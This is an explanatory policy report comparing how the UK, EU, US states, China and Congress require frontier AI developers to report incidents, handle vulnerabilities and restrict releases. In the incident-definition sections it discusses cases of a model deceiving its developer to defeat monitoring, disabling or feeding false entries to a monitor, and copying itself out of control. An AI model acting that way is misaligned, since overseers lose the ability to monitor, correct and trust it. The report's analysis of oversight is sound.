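# How governments handle incidents, vulnerabilities and release decisions at frontier AI developers

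## What governments asked of frontier AI developers, from 2023 to 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train such models. Since 2023 governments have asked these developers to report incidents, receive and pass on reports of vulnerabilities, show models to officials before release, hold back a release, and limit who may use a model. The first requests were suggestions, but by the end of 2026 some had become legal duties.

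The definition of a frontier model is relative, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. A rule for "frontier models" therefore covers different models each year without anyone amending it. This is convenient for drafters but leaves companies unsure whether the rule applies to them, so legislators have often added a fixed test, such as the amount of computation used in training.

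A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer. Most leading developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model over the internet through a programming interface (API). Others publish the weights, after which no one can recall them. Developers and outside testers run evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's abilities and tendencies. They also do red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Many developers have published a safety framework, a document setting out which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

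### Why governments lack information

Officials depend on developers for most of what they know about these models. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an early official catalogue of safety practices, described a "large information asymmetry" between developers and the people who oversee or use their systems.

Developers cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so they test it at intervals during training. These tests miss some abilities, which are discovered only once millions of people are using the model. Harm can also occur before release, if someone steals the weights or staff use the model inside the company. An official who first hears of a model on launch day has missed both the testing during training and any harm that occurred before release.

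After a model is released, evidence of incidents collects in the developer's own records. Unlike a train crash, which happens in public, the use of a model to write malicious code may leave no trace except an entry in a usage log that only the company can read. The company also decides how long to keep the log, and the UK government noted that investigators of severe misuse may need entries from several months back.

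Unless a law requires otherwise, a developer can decide to release a model without consulting anyone. It can later withdraw a model that it serves through an API, but publishing a model's weights cannot be undone.

### The British paper of October 2023

In September 2023, the UK Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. A later ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed a seventh developer, Inflection.

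The government published *Emerging processes* on the same day so that readers could compare the companies' policies with it. *Emerging processes* covered practices that some developers already followed and others that academics and civil society groups were still discussing. Officials took advice from research organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, and showed the text to the companies before publication.

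The paper has nine areas. Six of them touch on information sharing, vulnerability reports, release or access.

| Area | What the government suggested to developers | Procedure concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | Set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each one, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. | Release |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models during training, before release and afterwards, and let independent outsiders test them too. | Release |
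| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments, other developers and the public about models, risks and incidents, each in suitable detail. | Information sharing |
| 4. Security controls including securing model weights | Protect weights, data and computer systems against theft, including theft by insiders. | Access |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Open a clear channel through which outsiders can report weaknesses in a model. | Vulnerability reports |
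| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | Develop watermarks and other means of recognising what a model has produced. | None directly |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Study the risks, work with outside researchers, and build tools against the harms. | None directly |
| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Watch for misuse, restrict suspicious users, and be ready to withdraw a model quickly. | Access and release |
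| 9. Data input controls and audits | Check training data for material that could give a model dangerous capabilities, and remove it where appropriate. | None directly |

Areas 2 to 7 follow commitments that leading companies made in July 2023. The government added the last two areas. Capability scaling was the newest idea on the list, and several developers had begun to practise it.

Officials outlined a timetable for sharing information, starting well before release. Before training, a developer would give the authorities a general description of the model, the maximum computing power it planned to use and where, and evidence from smaller models that the full run was not too risky. During training, it would report test results, including any dangerous capabilities and whether it had expected them. At release, it would give the authorities a full account and publish an edited version. Developers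 would also report safety and security incidents, including near misses, whether or not the model was on the market.

The advice on vulnerabilities was more tentative. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software commonly tells the maker first and the public later, and the prospect of publication pushes the maker to fix it. The UK government doubted that this would work for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, because nobody may know how to fix them. Publishing a jailbreak mostly helps attackers if there is no fix coming.

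The more practical suggestions, on release and access, were that developers start with small, reversible deployments, rehearse withdrawing a model, and consider limiting the riskiest forms of access to verified users in established organisations. American officials returned to that last idea in 2026, under the name "trusted partners".

These practices were voluntary. The government described the paper as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and told readers not to treat it as policy that must be enacted. Each developer would judge which practices suited it. The paper set no deadlines or penalties, and it often named no recipient for the information developers were to share. The phrase "relevant government authorities" was partly a placeholder, because ministers were still considering which institutions should receive the information. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had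 announced a British AI Safety Institute only the day before publication. The paper is most useful as an inventory of practices, several of which, including incident reports and published safety frameworks, later became compulsory in some places.

### From promises to law

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights and make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

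President Joe Biden turned part of this into an obligation on 30 October 2023, three days after the British paper, with an order that appears in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It concerned "dual-use foundation models": broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

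- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards, because the test was what the model could do without them. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports on the training of such models, who owned and possessed them, and their test results. Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* traces this power to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The reporting duty was meant to be continuous, as a commentary on JD Supra pointed out. However, President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025,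 his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Also on 30 October 2023, the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which they had drawn up in talks called the Hiroshima Process. Its eleven points cover many of the same topics as the British paper, including reporting incidents and sharing information with governments. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has published companies' own accounts of how they apply the code.

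At Bletchley, four large developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Nick Clegg of Meta defended the delay, saying that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

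The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France, to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 countries had also agreed to work on shared thresholds.

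Compliance was partial. Four more companies joined later, and when the evaluation organisation METR compiled its undated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published such a policy. The signatories had also not specified what they would tell governments during training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) gives a more specific list, including the location and ownership of the computing clusters, their security measures, and how many weeks the evaluators will have.

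Legislators then began to write duties into law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose models, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers. The state laws may not last in their present form, because a bipartisan draft in Congress, which the law firm Pillsbury described in June 2026, would temporarily override some state AI laws. At the federal level, Trump chose a voluntary scheme. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June, invites developers to submit models with advanced cyber capabilities for government testing and expressly creates no mandatory licence.

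### Four degrees of legal force

The practical difference between these instruments is what happens to a developer that declines to go along.

With guidance, nothing happens. A company could ignore the British paper of 2023 without breaking its word to anyone.

A company that breaks a voluntary agreement risks its reputation. A Seoul signatory that drops a promise can expect criticism, but the agreement contains no penalty. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons.

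California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, ordinarily within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine from those that do not. Because the duty is set by statute, it does not end when the governor changes. Biden's reporting requirement was also compulsory, but it depended on a presidential order, which the next president revoked.

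An emergency order is a command to a particular company that takes effect at once, under powers officials already hold. The leading example came on 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's voluntary scheme, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) connects the letter with reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and could use their hacking abilities. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

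Lutnick relied on export-control law, but it is uncertain whether that law applies. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also treated remote use of software as not an export. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for restricting all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer sued. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5.

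The advantage of such an order is speed, but outsiders can hardly check it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had not published the text. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", as quoted in 1News' *New AI models taken offline after sudden Trump export ban order* (2026).

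The episode also makes the degrees of compulsion harder to tell apart. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that developers learned from the June letter what "voluntary" meant, and that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system. Another developer's conduct offers some support for this. On 26 June it limited a launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, calling the limit a short-term step. No public order compelled it and it was legally free to refuse, but it had just watched a competitor lose its products within hours.

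### The public bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, tests frontier models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can request documents, run evaluations and seek fines. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, registers generative AI services that could influence public opinion. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53.

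Several US agencies share the work. Developers' main point of contact is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with companies and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Order 14409. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directs the defence of civilian federal networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, and the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

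CAISSI opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Agencies applied the order unevenly, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre's place in government may also be changing. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information, citing a White House official, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the National Cyber Director and the president's science policy chief.

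## Which events must be reported

An incident-reporting law requires a developer to report only the events that meet its definition. Officials may never learn of a theft or malfunction that falls just outside that definition unless the developer reports it voluntarily.

The EU, California and New York statutes each define a narrow class of grave events rather than "AI incident" in general, and the EU's class differs from the American one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions with researchers' definitions and finds that the main difference is whether harm must have occurred. Most policy definitions require it, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm" events.

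### The OECD's definitions

The OECD's vocabulary is the usual starting point, and the EU tries to follow it where it can. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, count an event, or a series of events, as an AI incident if it causes harm that stems, even indirectly, from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. Four types of harm count:

- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
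- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" includes money and an organisation's reputation.

This definition is broad. It covers development, so a company can cause an incident before it releases anything, for example by training a model on copyrighted work without permission. "Use" includes misuse, so a model that works as designed can be involved in an incident if a criminal abuses it. The definition also covers a "series of events", so small harms can add up to a serious one.

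The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms, and it counts near misses as hazards. A serious AI incident is one that causes, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The definitions are not binding, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which categories to regulate and what counts as "serious". A reporting duty based on the hazard definition would be hard to apply, because "plausibly" sets no minimum probability. If a model has millions of users, almost any dangerous answer could plausibly lead to harm somewhere.

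### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of four results.

- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** One victim is enough.
- **A "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure.** Both adjectives must apply, so a grave power cut that engineers repair within days might not qualify.
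- **An infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.** The Act sets no level of severity here, although the OECD's definition of a serious incident does. Read literally, one discriminatory decision by a hiring tool could qualify.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Harm to "communities", which is on the OECD's list, is absent.

All four describe something that has already happened, so a near miss is not a serious incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has broadly criticized many of the terms as vague or undefined. "Incident" itself is undefined, which makes the definition partly circular.

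Two separate duties rely on this definition, and commentators often treat them as one. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office. By default, a model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A frontier developer is therefore subject to Article 55 because of its model, and to Article 73 only if it also provides a high-risk system.

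In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents that covers Article 73 and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so frontier developers cannot simply treat it as their instructions. Sidhu and colleagues also mention only Article 73 when they discuss what the EU definition triggers. That article has exceptions that are irrelevant to general-purpose models. Under *Article 73*, makers of certain medical devices, and some providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, need to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

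Article 3(49) fits Article 55 awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models. Other companies build a developer's model into their own products. If one of those products contributes to a death, the developer has to learn of the death and work out whether its model played a part.

Providers of general-purpose models may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories' commitments include reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights. Article 3(49) does not list these breaches among the results that make an incident serious.

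### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents, although the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident.

Legislators changed all four before the bill passed. The earlier wording appears in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 2025 hearing.

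| Kind of event | Bill in July 2025 | Statute as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or theft | The same acts, but only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same financial threshold, but more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
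| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception by a model | Deceiving the developer to defeat its controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit this | The same, but only if the deception also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), from September, lists these changes among several that addressed opponents' concerns. It describes some categories as now limited to events that "actually result in harm". The lower casualty figure instead made the law slightly broader.

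The most consequential change is that weight theft must be reported only if it results in injury. Copying the weights doesn't injure anyone by itself. Any injury would come later, when someone uses the copy, and the developer may have no way to see that happen. The state would then receive its first mandatory report after the harm, too late to prevent it. A single bodily injury is enough to meet the condition, but someone has to connect it to the theft.

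Catastrophic harm has conditions of its own. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

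A billion-dollar cyberattack in which a human hacker directs the model at every step would therefore probably fall outside the definition. The July bill covered assistance with a cyberattack, as well as harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". The statute instead requires a single incident, so twenty separate attacks that each seriously injured five people might not together count as a reportable event.

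The statute also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The statute does not quite settle how much harm has to occur. The natural reading of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is that the casualties or losses must pass the threshold.

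SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The bill's July wording covered a case where a model escapes its developer's control and empties thousands of bank accounts without injuring anyone. Under the enacted wording, the developer must report such a case only if the losses exceed $1 billion and so count as catastrophic harm.

Deception is the only kind of event that requires no harm. It is reportable only if the model deceives its developer, not just a customer, in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The exception for evaluations covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior", so it does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its coding skill. Some exception is sensible, because a developer that deliberately provokes deception in the laboratory would otherwise have to report each successful experiment.

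The last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is largely left to the developer's judgment. The statute gives no method for measuring the increase, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

The enacted law also omits one proposed trigger. In July the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to an amendment that would have required developers to report the first time a model crossed certain capability thresholds that they had set themselves. The state would then have learned about a danger before any event occurred.

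### New York's change of definition

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a different test. It tied reportable incidents to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. Events that had not caused such harm, such as the theft of model weights, could still qualify if they gave demonstrable evidence that the risk of critical harm had increased.

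Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's law replaced this with California's term and definition. The casualty threshold fell from 100 or more to more than 50, which would by itself make the rule stricter, but New York also adopted California's injury condition, and its law became weaker on stolen weights. Companies benefit because they have to classify events only once for the two states, but an event that California's definition misses will also go unreported in New York.

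### The dispute over near misses

Supporters of wider reporting argue that because disasters are rare, officials who collect reports only of catastrophes may have nothing to study for years, and then receive their first report too late to prevent the harm.

Precursors are informative because they happen far more often than disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails independently in one attempt out of 100. In a million attempts, all three fail together about once, while exactly one fails about 29,000 times. A register of failures would therefore show which safeguard was weakest long before a disaster occurred. AI safeguards may not fail independently, since a model that can deceive one monitor may well deceive the next. In that case, single failures would be fewer, but each would be a more serious warning.

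*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, argues that governments should collect reports of adverse events because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It cites other fields in which governments receive reports of medical complications, equipment failures and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favour mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity.

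Opponents' first objection to a broad duty is the workload it creates for the companies that write the reports and the agencies that receive them, especially if officials have to review each one manually. An agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one.

Their other objection is liability. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained that SB 53 could impose a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and that a company may not know all the facts within the 15 days allowed. SB 53 mostly covers actual harm. The objection is stronger for near misses, where a company must judge what could have happened and a prosecutor may review that judgement after a real disaster. A report could also become evidence that the company knew of a danger. California reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from its public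 records law, though officials may still pass them to other parts of government.

The workload argument is strong against a general duty to report anything that could plausibly cause harm, but much weaker against a duty to report a short list of specific precursors. Few companies train frontier models, and a company can recognise the theft of a model's weights without speculating about what might have followed, so an agency could handle every report of such a theft. California requires a report of weight theft only if it leads to injury, a condition that is hard to defend on grounds of volume. The extra condition on deception is easier to justify, because without it a company might have to report to the state that a model had concealed one skipped check from a monitoring tool.

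One compromise, recommended by Bommasani and colleagues, is to require reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users. California has adopted part of this. Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, but the same narrow definition applies.

Any wider reporting duty would also need a rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many people or many deployments of one model. If 10,000 users exploit the same weakness in a model's safeguards, a developer could file one report or 10,000, and the workload argument depends heavily on which of these the rule requires.

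### Three invented events

The table applies each definition to three hypothetical cases.

| Event | OECD | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals a model's weights, with no injury so far | Hazard, arguably an incident | Doubtful under Article 3(49); reportable under the Code of Practice | Not reportable |
| A model disables its monitor during ordinary work, with no harm | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Reportable only if the model used deception and catastrophic risk rose materially |
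| A model helps a user towards a biological weapon, and police stop the user in time | Serious hazard | Not a serious incident | Probably not reportable |

The stolen model is a hazard under the OECD's definition because the thief could use it to do harm. The theft may also be an incident, since financial loss counts as harm to property, but the loss comes from a burglary and not clearly from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system. The same doubt arises under the EU's "serious harm to property". In California the theft is not a catastrophic harm, even though the weights might well be worth more than $1 billion and the statute protects intangible property, because a human thief took the weights and the model did none of the three things on the statute's list. The answer could be different if the model had copied itself out of the company, because it would then have evaded its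 developer's control.

In the second case, much depends on how the model disabled the monitor. If it switched off a logging tool because the tool slowed its work, and openly recorded doing so, there would be no obvious deception and the developer would probably have nothing to report. If it instead fed the tool false entries, the deception would be clear, and the only remaining question would be whether there was a catastrophic risk. The developer would judge that first, and if it decided there was no such risk, the state might never learn that the question had come up.

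The weapon case shows that California's law does not match its stated purpose. The committee's September analysis gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an incident that developers must immediately report to law enforcement. But the statute covers only harm that has resulted from a catastrophic risk, and here the police prevented the harm. The special rule for imminent danger does not change this, because it applies only to what is already a critical safety incident. A court might rely on the committee's example to read the law more broadly, but a company's lawyer who read only the statute could reasonably advise that no report was due.

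## How an incident report is made and who receives it

A developer that finds an event meeting one of these definitions must report it to a government office within a set time. California, New York and Illinois require a short notice. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise a longer report, then updates, and finally an explanation of the cause.

### Finding out

A developer may detect the theft of model weights in its own logs, but an injury usually happens on someone else's premises and involves another company's product.

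Signatories to the Code of Practice, which the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website reproduces, agree to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. They also agree to tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report an incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants providers to collect evidence before anything goes wrong, because the traces of an incident are often scattered and easily lost by the time a provider notices it.

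California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they approach identifying critical safety incidents. It lets them choose the method and does not list places to look.

### Notices to the American states

**California.** Under the reporting section of SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The form has four items:

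- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened;
- whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of a model.

Developers file incident reports through a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also use the portal to send required summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

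If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The statute does not specify which authority, so the developer has to choose. It can meet this rule without contacting the Office of Emergency Services, but the safest reading is that the 15-day report is still due.

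**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same four items and has the same 24-hour rule, but the ordinary deadline is 72 hours. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office may add requirements by regulation, including for information that emerges after an incident.

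**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones the requirements for safety frameworks and audits to 2028 but sets no later date for incident reports, so developers should expect to file them from the start of 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The 24-hour rule is the same as California's.

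The three laws count the reporting deadline from different moments. In California, it runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word the reporting section does not define. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York, it runs from that moment or from when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on day 1 that a stolen model led to an injury, and prove it on day 30. In California, the company could argue that it has until day 45 to report. In Illinois and New York, the report would be due weeks before the company had proof.

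None of the four items in this early notice covers who was hurt, what caused the incident or what the company has done about it. A developer that learns more may amend its report, but none of the three laws requires it to, so the notice it files on the third day, when it knows least, could be the only one the state receives.

Officials in all three states must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The reporting sections of the laws don't give them the power to make a company withdraw a model or hand over its logs. California's legislature wrote that timely reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", but the state would have to rely on powers in other laws to respond.

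### The EU's series of reports

Signatories of the Code of Practice report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time limit for the initial report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
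| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Companies have longer to report a death than a theft, possibly because officials can still contain a theft or a failing power grid.

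The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. If the company lacks some of this information, it notes in the report what is missing.

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company sends a final report with a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The report also includes related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses, so the AI Office can still learn about some near misses. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

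The Code also has a partial rule for counting recurring failures. If several similar incidents occur within the time limits, a signatory may put them all in the report on the first one.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that has not signed the Code must still report under Article 55 of the AI Act, but the only deadline is "without undue delay". The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, by demanding information or recalling a model, began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

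### China and Britain

China's reporting duties come from rules on online services and cybersecurity, which apply to far more companies than just frontier developers. Under its 2023 interim measures for generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The measures do not set a deadline in hours for the report.

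The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, set short deadlines. An ordinary network operator has four hours to report a sufficiently serious incident to the provincial internet office. An operator of critical information infrastructure has one hour to inform its sector's regulator and the police. Companies that do not yet know all the facts report what they have and add the rest later. After dealing with the incident, they have 30 days to send an analysis of its causes and consequences.

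Officials grade these incidents by their effects on networks, data and the public. An AI model disabling a large online service would probably qualify, but a model deceiving its developer without disrupting anything probably would not, although California might require a report of the deception.

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. A developer may have to report one under another law, for example to the data protection regulator within 72 hours if it involves a breach of personal data. Otherwise, the company decides whether to tell the UK AISI or a minister.

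### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal duty of this kind either, but two bills introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would create one.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Commerce Department would designate which developers the bill covers. The bill covers attempts by a model to evade human oversight and unauthorised access to model weights. Developers would have to report an incident to the Commerce Secretary within seven days of learning of it and send updates as they learned more, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious cases, according to AllMind's *US lawmaker introduces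 bill to require AI companies to report critical incidents*. Moran's office argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. The new bill shortens the deadline for incident reports from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Under three of the bill's four categories, an incident can be reportable without causing harm.

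A federal rule could also change what the states receive. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting standards if its own are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then comply with SB 53's reporting section by following the federal rule, even if that rule requires no report to California. New York has a similar procedure but requires the developer to send the state's office a copy of the federal report at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. Moran's seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's limit but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, so those two states would have a reason to reject it.

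### An incident on 1 March 2027

Suppose a hacker used an AI model to attack a factory in Illinois, and a worker suffered burns. The police seize a file from the hacker's computer. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer in California confirms that the file is a stolen copy of its model's weights. Until then, it had no reason to suspect a theft. The developer offers the model in all three states and in the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

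Because the theft led to a bodily injury, it is a critical safety incident in all three states. The Code would cover the theft even without the injury. The table shows what the company has to do at each time and what it might know by then. All times are in California time.

| Deadline | Report due | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | Warning to an appropriate authority under the state laws, if more people are in imminent danger | The hacker has the weights and a worker has burns. Nobody knows whether other copies exist. |
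| 4 March, 09:00 | Notices to New York's office and to Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | Logs show that the copying took place on 9 February. The way in is unknown. |
| 6 March | Initial report to the EU's AI Office on the theft | A stolen staff password is the likely way in. The company has replaced all passwords. |
| 16 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services; EU limit for serious harm to health | The company has confirmed how the hacker got in and found no second theft. |
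| 3 April | Update to the AI Office, if the initial report went in on 6 March | Police have found another copy on a rented server and seized it. |
| 11 June | Final report to the AI Office, if the company resolves the incident on 12 April | The company can explain the theft, the attack and which safeguards failed. |

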